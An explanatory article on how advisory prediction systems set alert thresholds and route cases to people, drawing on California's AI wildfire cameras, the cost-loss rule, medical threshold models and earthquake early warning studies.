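# Escalation thresholds and routing of predictions in advisory AI systems

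## From prediction to human action: how an advisory system works

An advisory AI system estimates how likely an event is, such as a fire, a flood or a cancer, and leaves the response to a person. Whoever runs the system has to set an alert threshold, which is how high an estimate must be before the system sends an alert. They also need a rule for who receives each case, if anyone (routing), and a way to pass a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority (escalation).

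An advisory system's output has an effect only if a person decides to act on it, whereas an autonomous system's output triggers the action without a person deciding on that case.

California's wildfire cameras are advisory in this sense, and officials have described the system in enough detail to trace an alert from a mountaintop camera to a fire engine.

### From camera to fire engine

ALERTCalifornia, a programme of the University of California San Diego, runs the cameras. It had 1,039 in the summer of 2023 and has more than 1,300 in 2026, on peaks, towers and rooftops across the state. Each camera makes a full rotation every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per rotation, day and night, according to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, a newspaper report from September 2025. On a clear day the range is about 60 miles. Burke (2026), in *AI-powered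 camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*, reports a total of more than 7 million images a day.

There were too many cameras for staff to watch. Before the software arrived, an operator in each command centre of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, turned the cameras by remote control, hoping to spot smoke. *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection* (Kauffman, 2023) reports that some centres had more than 20 cameras to cover.

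A program from DigitalPath, a company in Chico, California, now scans the images first. It is a convolutional neural network, a kind of software trained on labelled pictures to recognise a visual pattern, in this case smoke. When part of an image resembles smoke, the program draws a red box around it and compares views from other cameras to locate the smoke. It also merges sightings of the same fire so that dispatchers get one message per incident. The message gives an estimated location and what ALERTCalifornia called, in a 2023 announcement, a "percentage of certainty". This percentage is the score, the number that a system attaches to a case, often meant as the probability of the event.

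All 21 CAL FIRE command centres receive these messages. Trained staff look at the camera feed and judge whether the thing in the red box is a fire, and only they can send engines. At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, an alert came in for a spot near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at the Grass Valley centre checked the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 feet by 30 feet.

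Afterwards the staff's verdict, fire or no fire, goes back to the developers as training data.

The score indicates only whether a detection is smoke from an unwanted fire, not how large the fire is or where it will go. In *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026), Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the think tank RAND, points out that after a correct detection, people still have to decide whether to send help or keep watching, where to send help, and whether to think about evacuation.

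### The threshold and the four outcomes

The software forwards very few images, although it could forward every one with the faintest trace of haze. *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California* (Caulfield, 2023), a post on the blog of the chipmaker NVIDIA, reported that the program cut about 8 million images a day to around 100 alerts, or one in 80,000. This figure comes from a supplier and is rough (the same post also gives a range of 50 to 300 detected events a day), but its order of magnitude explains why the threshold has to be strict. If the program wrongly flagged just one image in 10,000, then 7 million images a day would produce 700 wrong flags daily, before any duplicates were merged.

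Once there is a threshold, every case ends in one of four ways.

- **Correct alert:** the system sends an alert and there is a fire, as at Auburn.
- **False alarm:** the system sends an alert and there is no fire. CAL FIRE officials told Kauffman about morning fog, dust behind trucks and smudges. Steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field in Sonoma County, set off alerts until the developers trained the program to ignore it.
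- **Missed event:** there is a fire and no alert. A fire at the bottom of a canyon may burn for some time before any camera has a view of its smoke.
- **Correct silence:** there is no fire and no alert. Nearly all of the daily millions of images belong here.

*AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025) includes a case in which the software was right not to raise an alert. A fire captain in Santa Barbara County described a call reporting what looked like a boat on fire off the coast. Staff checked the cameras and found a thick marine layer, the low cloud that forms over cool sea water. The false alarm came from the caller, and the software had not flagged the cloud. The captain took the episode as proof that people and AI need each other, which may be true.

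When a prediction falls below the threshold, even an advisory system decides the case without human review. Staff also know least about these cases, because they confirm or reject only alerts. They learn of a missed fire only if somebody phones it in, and they never learn of one that burns out unseen.

### The yearly figures

CAL FIRE had 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction in 2024. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone had called 911. Brian York, the agency's deputy chief for fire intelligence, gave GovTech these numbers. His colleague Phillip SeLegue told Heydenfeldt that "before" means the detection preceded the fire's first entry in the computer-aided dispatch system, which emergency centres use to log and coordinate their responses.

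The 636 early detections are 38% of the fires that the cameras picked up, and about 8% of all the fires. In 2023 Kauffman passed on a CAL FIRE statement that AI had detected 40% of fires before a 911 call. Going by the 2024 counts, this probably meant 40% of the fires that the AI detected, rather than of all fires.

The cameras did not pick up the other 5,885 fires. These count as missed events, but a lower threshold would not have caught all of them, since some burned where no camera had a view. Not every miss is a loss either, because people in towns phone in a fire almost as soon as it starts, and the cameras add little there.

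The figures for 2025 are much higher. SeLegue says in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires that year, over half of them before any 911 report. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a page of achievements up to 2026, repeats both numbers. However, the SecurityInfoWatch article, which draws on an announcement by the camera maker Axis, also describes the 3,600 as incidents in which the programme "supported response efforts", which need not mean it detected them. Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) gives a lower count of fires flagged before the public reported them. It credits the Alert West platform, which DigitalPath set up to offer its software across the western states, with more than 900 in California in 2025, whereas SeLegue's figures imply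 over 1,800. The two organisations may be counting different cameras, or may mean different things by "before".

None of these yearly figures comes with a count of false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system works. The closest substitute is pilot data that the *Los Angeles Times* obtained for *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023), covering nearly two months when six command centres had the software. The program sent alerts for 128 incidents before any 911 call. Of these, 77 were confirmed fires and 51 (40%) were not. This was the program's first summer, and the count leaves out alerts that came after a call, so the rate today could be quite different.

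Neal Driscoll, who founded ALERTCalifornia, told Pineda and Peterson that human intervention keeps the risk of false positives low. That is surely true of sending out fire engines, since a dispatcher who recognises a dust cloud does not send a crew to it. But the dispatcher still has to stop and look, and Roberts says that false alarms take up time and attention.

### Moving the threshold

An invented example shows the difficulty with simply lowering the threshold to catch more fires. Suppose that in one month the software picks out 1,000 patches of possible smoke, of which 100 are fires, and gives each patch a score of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The operator can choose the score at which alerts begin.

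| Alert threshold | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed events | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 880 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 810 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 207 | 7 | 693 |

As the threshold falls, the system misses fewer fires but raises more false alarms, and each additional fire caught brings more false alarms than the last. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches ten more fires and adds ten false alarms. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 catches 13 more fires but adds 117 false alarms, or nine per fire, and more than two thirds of all alerts are then false. No row in the table has few of both errors. Reducing both would require better software or better-placed cameras, which would change the numbers in every row. With the current software, the best row depends on how much worse a missed fire is than an unnecessary look at a screen.

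Detected fires rose from 1,668 in 2024 to 3,600 in 2025. Better software, more cameras or a busier fire year could explain the increase, but a lower threshold would also have raised the count. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises correct alerts from 50 to 80 and more than quadruples false alarms. If an agency publishes only its correct alerts, readers cannot tell whether the system improved or the threshold was lowered.

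### Calibration

The meaning of a 0.3 threshold depends on how well the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of all cases scored 0.3 turn out to be events. The invented scores above are calibrated. Of the 1,000 patches, 100 scored 0.3, and 30 of those were fires. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds alerts for these 100 patches, so it produces 30 more correct alerts and 70 more false alarms.

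Suppose only 10 of the 100 had been fires. The score would then overstate the risk threefold, and the same step would catch 10 more fires and add 90 false alarms. An operator who chose 0.3 because they considered two or three false alarms per extra fire tolerable would be getting nine, and could not tell from the screen.

A calibrated program can still be useless. If it gave all 1,000 patches a score of 0.1, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 100 of them are fires, but no threshold could separate the fires from the fog. Scores can also be accurate on average but wrong in a particular place. Before the developers dealt with the Geysers, an alert from that corner of Sonoma County was much less likely to be a real fire than an alert with the same score elsewhere.

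CAL FIRE could use its own records to check whether the Californian percentages are calibrated. Staff mark alerts as fire or no fire, so someone would only have to group past alerts by percentage and work out what share of each group were real fires. Kauffman reports that officials use the percentage to gauge how quickly the AI is learning. That works only if the share of real fires rises with the percentage, because a program can become more confident without being right more often.

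### Other emergency tasks

Smoke detection is one of many uses. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters. Some systems forecast floods, landslides and earthquakes. Others assess damage from aerial pictures, or sort social media posts into requests for rescue and offers of donations. Some estimate which supplies an area will need, and one matches displaced households to temporary housing.

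Performance figures in this literature need careful reading. The review cites a result of 99% accuracy for wildfire detection, but accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, including those where it correctly sends no alert. When events are rare, those cases make up most of the score. In the invented month above, a program that never sent an alert would be 90% accurate and would miss every fire.

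Much of this work also remains at the research stage. Domfeh and Dancy found that many systems had been tested only in narrow settings, with particular types of disaster. Shams reviewed 27 sources in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and likewise found mostly concepts and simulations, with little testing in real emergencies.

Wildfire cameras are further along than most such systems. Pano AI, which sells a similar service for around $50,000 per camera a year, has cameras in 17 American states and says it detected 725 wildfires in the country in 2025. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility and a Pano customer, told Pineda and Peterson that Pano's alerts arrive on average about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. Arizona's routing differs slightly from California's. When a camera in the Coconino National Forest detected what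 looked like smoke in March 2026, analysts ruled out cloud and dust before alerting the state's forest service and the utility. Firefighters held the fire to under 7 acres.

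## How the costs of error set the threshold

Weather forecasters weigh missed events against false alarms with the cost-loss rule, which dates from the early twentieth century. Developers of AI forecasts still use it. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, applies the rule to test whether the forecasts would save users money.

### The cost-loss rule

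Take a town that can put up flood barriers at a cost C. With the barriers up, a flood does no damage. If the barriers stay in the shed and a flood comes, the town loses L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compares the two choices over all the occasions when the event has the same probability p. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L on a share p of those occasions and nothing on the rest, which comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

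p × L > C, or p > C / L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting.

Suppose a town spends 20,000 each time it puts up flood barriers, and the barriers prevent 1,000,000 in damage if a flood comes. The action threshold is 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.02. At a flood probability of 0.05, the town would spend 20,000 to avoid an average loss of 50,000, and at 0.01 it would spend the same amount to avoid an average loss of 10,000. If it acted 50 times at a probability of exactly 0.02, it would break even on average, spending 1,000,000 to prevent one flood's damage, and 49 of the 50 actions would be false alarms. So a high share of false alarms does not prove that the threshold is wrong.

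The threshold is lower when the protective action is less burdensome, which is one reason earthquake alerts go out for shaking too weak to do damage. An alert from an advisory system takes only a person's attention, a much smaller burden than sending a fire engine or ordering an evacuation, so the threshold for alerting can be lower than the threshold for acting.

### The general form

Outside weather forecasting, people usually start from the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event, each measured against what the right decision would have cost in the same circumstances. At probability p, acting wastes F on a share 1 − p of occasions, and not acting wastes M on a share p. Acting is better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

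p > F / (F + M).

This agrees with C/L. If no flood comes, a town that put up its barriers has spent C when the right decision would have cost nothing, so F = C. If a flood comes, an unprotected town loses L, but the right decision would have cost C, so M = L − C. The sum F + M is therefore L, and the threshold is C/L. In the example, F is 20,000, M is 980,000 and the threshold is again 0.02.

The two ratios are easy to confuse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, and shows that the cost table supplied with a well-known set of loan data contains this mistake. A 2024 version of the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, uses the wrong ratio. It gives the two errors costs of 1 and 5 and sets the threshold at 1/5, but the general form gives 1/6.

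In the invented smoke table, if a missed fire is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The program gives no scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so alerts should begin at 0.3. With a weight of 1 for each false alarm and 4 for each missed fire, the rows total 250, 220, 170 and 235 from top to bottom. The 0.3 row has the lowest total, which agrees with the formula.

### What an overstated score costs

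The rule applies to probabilities, but the town has a score. Suppose the flood model overstates every risk by a factor of two. A score of 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.02, so the town puts up its barriers. The real probability is 0.015, so the town pays 20,000 to avoid an average loss of 15,000 and is 5,000 worse off on average. It also loses money on average at every other score between 0.02 and 0.04. Above 0.04, putting up the barriers still saves money on average, but less than it would if the score were accurate.

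A model can start to overstate risks when events become rarer, even if the software hasn't changed. Elkan shows how to correct the model's probabilities if the events still look the same as before. For example, if 10% of cases in the training data were events, but only 5% of cases are events where the model now runs, a case that it scores at 0.03 has a real probability of about 0.014.

### The same rule in medicine

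Doctors face the town's problem when they have to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the choice between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. When no further test is available there is only one threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

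1 / (1 + B/H).

B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who does not. H is therefore the cost of a false alarm (F) and B the cost of a missed case (M), so the threshold F / (F + M) becomes H / (H + B). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

Once doctors have chosen a threshold, they can ask whether a model does any good at it. Decision curve analysis answers this with a quantity called net benefit:

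net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

Here N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. True positives are patients with the disease whom the model flags, and false positives are flagged patients without it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the last factor, t/(1 − t), to an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments offset the benefit of finding one patient with the disease.

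Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a model called ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10% the model flagged 414 of them, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign. The net benefit is

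414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44.

The model's net benefit is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no unnecessary advanced surgery. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero, but giving it to all 894 women has a net benefit of 0.43, so the model adds only a little over 0.01. The gain looks larger when expressed as operations avoided. At the same exchange rate, it equals sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

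According to Vickers and colleagues, the threshold has to come from the relative harms of the two errors, before anyone looks at the model's curve. Some researchers instead look for the threshold at which the curve is best and then recommend it, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding.

### Objections to the rule

The rule requires C and L to be on the same scale, which is difficult when the loss includes deaths, as it can in a flood. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) include human suffering in the loss from a disaster, but they have to assume that someone can put a number on it. The usual reply is that the rule needs only the ratio of C to L, which people can give without putting a price on a life. For example, Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which implies a threshold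 of 10%.

Preferences can also reflect fear of a ruinous loss. A town that one flood would bankrupt may sensibly pay for barriers when the probability of a flood is 0.01, even though it loses money on average. Richardson thinks such risk-averse users are probably the majority. But people still disagree on the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues drew on discussions with clinicians from several countries and reported thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same ovarian surgery. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

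Another objection is that cases affect one another. Richardson's result holds only if the consequences stay the same over time, and in an emergency they may not. A town that put up its barriers on Monday spends little to keep them up on Tuesday. A fire engine sent to a dust cloud is unavailable for a fire that starts ten minutes later, so a false alarm does more harm on a busy day. Repeated false alarms may also make people slower to respond.

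Linked decisions can be treated as one problem, as Liljas and Murphy did for snow clearance in an analysis reproduced by the publisher Tudor Rose. The authorities use the chance of snow in each of four periods to decide whether to wake the crews and whether to salt the roads in advance. This works when someone can list the steps and estimate their costs, but it is much harder to put a value on the trust lost through one more false alarm.

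The simple rule also assumes that protection prevents all the damage. If the barriers stop only half of it, acting saves 500,000 rather than 1,000,000, and the threshold doubles to 0.04. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, treatment makes sense when a patient's risk of heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's own values, so the threshold doubles for a patient who minds the side effect twice as much as the heart attack.

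The standard approach is to count only the loss that acting would prevent, but intuition is a poor guide to the size of that loss. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in women who had been treated for ovarian cancer. Rising levels of a blood marker, CA-125, can reveal a relapse before symptoms do, but women who restarted treatment on that signal alone lived no longer than women who waited. If survival is the aim, early treatment prevented no loss, so no threshold could have justified it.

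Scores may also drift out of calibration, with the effects described above. One remedy is to recalibrate them. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study that predicts a chemical marker of brain tumours from scans, recalibration raised the net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold. Another is to leave the scores unchanged and use the alert threshold that would have cost least in the past. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* recommends this for weather forecasts because it makes calibration unnecessary.

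Cancer was 23% more common than the ADNEX model predicted. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, the action threshold is a 10% risk, but the cut-off on the model's scores that minimised total harm was 6%. That cut-off was the best for the 894 women in the data and may not be the best for others. For this reason, CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calls the value found by trying every threshold "potential value". Both remedies assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which is least certain for the rare disasters where the stakes are highest.

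No single threshold suits everyone. Richardson collects cost-loss ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, takes 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. A forecaster who issues only a yes or a no chooses one threshold for all of these users, and some of them would do better to ignore the forecast.

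The usual solution is to publish probabilities and let users apply their own thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for unusually cold temperatures one day ahead, yes-or-no forecasts had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.05 and 0.71, while probabilities had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 would therefore benefit only from the probabilities.

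This works well for a road authority with a budget and an analyst. It is less useful to a household, and it does not help with a siren, which is either on or off. Whoever controls the siren has to set one threshold for people who would each choose a different one. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, has published a method for deriving an optimal warning probability from an economic profile of the people who receive the warning and a profile of the service that issues it.

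### When blame falls on one side

Errors may also affect the person who sets the threshold personally. Suppose a town official expects to be sacked after a missed flood but to face only complaints after a false alarm, and so counts a miss as twice as bad as the town does. Doubling M from 980,000 to 1,960,000 lowers the official's threshold from 0.02 to about 0.01. At a probability of 0.015, the official orders the barriers and the town loses 5,000 on average, the same as with the overstated score.

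Officials have reason to fear a missed warning. The Spokesman-Review reported in July 2025 that the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, had dismissed the fire chief after the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people, and accused the chief of failing to warn adequately of the danger. Bass's own aides had received an email warning of damaging winds days before the fire. One dismissal cannot show that officials in general lower their thresholds, and direct evidence that they do is hard to find.

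The nearest evidence concerns doctors. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might need treatment and asked how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient and treating one unnecessarily. Thresholds based on this regret matched the doctors' choices slightly better than thresholds based on published benefits and harms, although the difference could be due to chance. A model that combined the two did best. Regret can raise a threshold as well as lower it, so the study supports only the general idea that personal stakes affect the decision.

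The official's lower threshold is correct for the costs the official faces, but whether it is right for the town depends on why the official gives a miss extra weight. If the extra weight reflects how the townspeople themselves feel about a ruinous flood, then 0.01 may be closer to what they want than 0.02, and the original costs were incomplete. If it reflects only the official's fear of dismissal, the town bears a burden to protect the official's job, and the threshold is wrong for the town. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies from the threshold alone. It would help to agree on the threshold before the flood season and afterwards judge the official on whether they kept to it.

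### Who sets the number

In practice, authority over the threshold is often divided, and sometimes nobody chooses a probability at all. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service decide when to issue a tornado warning, but Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) explain in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the agency has performance targets under a federal law. The targets cover the share of tornadoes detected, the share of warnings that prove false, and lead time, which is the time between an alert and the harm it warns of. They are the same for weak and violent tornadoes, although under the cost-loss rule the threshold should be lower where the preventable loss is greater.

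A target for false alarms can move the threshold without anyone saying so. According to *False alarms and close calls*, 76% of tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, and the agency aimed to reduce this to 70% by 2010. Better science would achieve that, but so would waiting for more evidence before each warning. False alarms did later fall, but detection and lead time got worse. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, said that forecasters' skill "hasn't changed" and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". In this case, the pressure to reduce false alarms worked against the fear of missing a tornado.

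In medicine, setting the threshold is formally a clinical decision. Van Calster and colleagues want doctors to base it on medical rather than statistical arguments, and accept that it may vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. Developers still narrow the choice. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* proposes thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending a cell sample to an expert. At 0.05 a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 0.30 about 2.3 times. A hospital that picks a threshold from this range is judging how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary referral, even if no one there has worked out the ratio.

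If nobody chooses a threshold, the software still uses one. Elkan points out that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use 0.5, which is right only if a missed event costs exactly as much as a false alarm. With that threshold, the town with the flood barriers would leave them in the shed at a flood probability of 0.4, accepting an average loss of 400,000 to save 20,000.

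## Earthquake alerts: why the alert threshold sits below the harm threshold

Earthquake warnings can also end up with a probability threshold of 0.5 that nobody chose. Suppose a factory's machines break when the ground shakes harder than a certain level. This level is the harm threshold, the strength of a hazard at which damage begins. The obvious rule is to alert the factory whenever the predicted shaking reaches the harm threshold. Because the prediction is a median, the real shaking is as likely to be stronger as weaker. The chance of damage is therefore 0.5 when the prediction equals the harm threshold, and the factory gets no alert when the chance is lower.

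Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated this rule in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* and found that it misses most damaging earthquakes, even if the system knows everything about each earthquake as soon as it begins.

### A simulation with perfect knowledge

An earthquake warning system detects the first, weaker waves and estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude (its size at the source). It then uses an equation to predict how hard the ground will shake at each distance, and alerts the places where the predicted shaking is above the alert threshold. All this takes seconds, so nobody has time to approve an alert before it goes out, and people decide only whether to take cover.

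The simulated system makes no mistakes in any of these steps. It has the correct magnitude and the full extent of the rupture at once, and it always calculates the correct median. It also never sends an alert for an earthquake that isn't happening. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's West Coast system, sent such an alert in December 2025 (USGS, 2026).

The only remaining error is the variation in the shaking itself. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site very differently, with a standard deviation of about a factor of two. The simulation measures shaking as peak ground acceleration, in percent of gravity. If the prediction is 10% of gravity, the real value lies between 5% and 20% about two thirds of the time.

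Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8 at random locations across California. For each one, they calculated the predicted shaking at a user's location and drew a random value around that prediction to represent the actual shaking. They then compared both values with harm thresholds of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of gravity, which range roughly from light to very strong shaking.

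At a harm threshold of 20%, the system caught only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Missed events made up 63% of the outcomes, correct alerts 25% and false alarms 12%. These shares exclude cases where the system correctly issued no alert, which are far more numerous and would grow without limit if the catalogue included ever smaller earthquakes. At a harm threshold of 2%, missed events and correct alerts were about equally common.

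The researchers repeated the exercise with 480,000 years of simulated earthquakes as felt in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. The proportions were similar in all four cities, so the result does not depend on the layout of particular faults.

### Why missed events dominate

Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, but the shaking at a given distance only halves. Actual shaking also varies around the prediction, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so it is quite common for an earthquake to shake a site twice as hard as predicted.

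To see how these numbers combine, suppose that a site has a harm threshold of 20% of gravity and that all the earthquakes happen at the same distance from it.

| Predicted shaking (% of gravity) | Number of earthquakes | Chance that real shaking exceeds 20% | Damaging earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 0.13% | 13 |

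An alert threshold of 20% catches about 6 of these 58 damaging earthquakes. The other 52 come from the bottom three rows, where each prediction of harmless shaking was reasonable and nearly always right. The example is cruder than the simulation, which mixes near and distant earthquakes and leaves out those below magnitude 4. The threshold caught 28% of damaging earthquakes in the simulation, rather than 10%, but it missed the rest for the same reason. Only about 5,100 in 10 million simulated earthquakes had a predicted shaking above 20%, and a tiny fraction of the others was enough to outnumber them.

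Faster sensors or better magnitude estimates cannot remove these missed events, because they occurred even in a simulated system where both were perfect. Minson and colleagues think methods that use shaking already measured during an earthquake could cut the variability by about 20%. Real systems add further errors, including in their magnitude estimates. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, underestimating the magnitude by half a unit puts the predicted shaking below 4% of gravity, and overestimating it by half a unit puts it above 10%.

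### Lowering the alert threshold

The remedy is to set the alert threshold for predicted shaking well below the harm threshold. To work out how far below, Minson and colleagues asked what share of preventable losses an alert system actually prevents.

With C and L as in the cost-loss rule, let r be L/C, the cost of damage divided by the cost of action. Suppose that for every correct alert there are m missed events and f false alarms. Without alerts, the user loses L in each damaging earthquake, which comes to L × (1 + m) per correct alert. With alerts, the user pays C for the correct alert, C × f for the false alarms and L × m for the missed events. The saving is the difference, L − C × (1 + f). Dividing it by the original loss gives

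cost reduction = (1 − (1 + f)/r) / (1 + m),

which is the formula in the paper.

With the harm threshold and the alert threshold both at 20% of gravity, m is 63/25, or 2.52, and f is 12/25, or 0.48. If damage costs ten times as much as action, the cost reduction is (1 − 0.148) / 3.52, or about 24%. A system with no errors would achieve 90%, since the user still has to pay for acting. If damage costs a hundred times as much as action, the reduction at these thresholds rises from 24% to only 28%, because users can't act on alerts they don't get.

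Minson and colleagues give results for several other alert thresholds, all with the same 20% harm threshold. The cost reductions in the table are calculated from the formula, except the 80%, which Minson and colleagues report. The 84% is calculated backward from that 80%.

| Alert threshold (% of gravity) | Chance of damage at that threshold | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Cost reduction, r = 10 | Cost reduction, r = 100 |
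|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 28% | 31% | 24% | 28% |
| 8.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 70% | 49% | 71% |
| 6.4 | 0.05 | 84% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

For the user with r = 10, lowering the alert threshold from 20% of gravity to 8.2% doubles the savings, even though 70% of the alerts are then false. Lowering it further to 6.4% costs more in unnecessary action than it saves in damage. The best row has a 0.1 chance of damage, as the cost-loss rule requires when C/L is 1/10. The user with r = 100 should be alerted at a 0.01 chance of damage. If shaking varies by a factor of two, that corresponds to a prediction of about 4% of gravity, a fifth of the harm threshold.

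The gap between the two thresholds therefore depends on the variability of the shaking and on the user's costs. The thresholds are equal when damage costs twice as much as action, since C/L is then 0.5. Minson and colleagues expect that even users with little tolerance for false alarms will do best with an alert threshold significantly below the harm threshold. By the cost-loss rule, this is wrong for users whose damage would cost less than twice as much as action. They should wait for a prediction above the harm threshold, although alerts save them very little, whichever threshold they use.

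For most people, getting under a desk takes a few seconds and little effort, while a falling bookshelf can injure or kill. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so such alerts probably don't suit nuclear plants, according to the paper.

The calculation simplifies by treating damage as certain above the harm threshold and impossible below it, whereas the likelihood of damage to real buildings rises gradually with shaking. Minson and colleagues reran the analysis with this gradual increase and reached the same conclusion, with smaller benefits. Like the cost-loss rule, the formula also leaves out any loss of trust from repeated false alarms. The researchers suggest that false alarms might even serve as drills, but they had no solid research on what the public wants from earthquake alerts.

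### Thresholds from past earthquakes

Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested the idea using maps of the shaking in 143 real earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. They measured shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, which describes its effects at a place. On this scale, 3 is weak, 4 is light, 6 is strong and 7 is very strong. For each target intensity from 4.0 to 6.0, they looked for the best alert threshold, judging the results by the area and the number of people alerted.

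Saunders and colleagues judged the best threshold to be the one that produced the most correct alerts while keeping most of the unnecessary ones to places where people would probably still feel some shaking. They call these unnecessary alerts "precautionary". The word matters because someone who receives an alert before a gentle tremor may not consider it a false alarm, even though the simulation defines it as one. They did not set a ratio of costs, so they avoided having to price an injury, but their method relies on a judgement about which alerts people will accept.

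The best thresholds were below the targets and also gave the longest warning times. However, Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2022) concluded in *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* that alert criteria have to vary by location to achieve the same level of performance everywhere.

### ShakeAlert's thresholds

ShakeAlert aims to warn people before strong shaking (intensity 6 or more), but it alerts them at much lower predicted intensities. USGS supplies the estimates, and separate operators deliver the alerts to phones. ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds* explains that an earthquake must pass two thresholds before a phone gets an alert, one for magnitude and one for the predicted intensity at the phone's location. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026) lists the current values.

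| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts (the federal system for all capable phones) | 5.0 | 4 |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | 4 |
| Android operating system | 4.5 | 3 |
| MyShake (an app that people have to download) | 4.5 | 3 |

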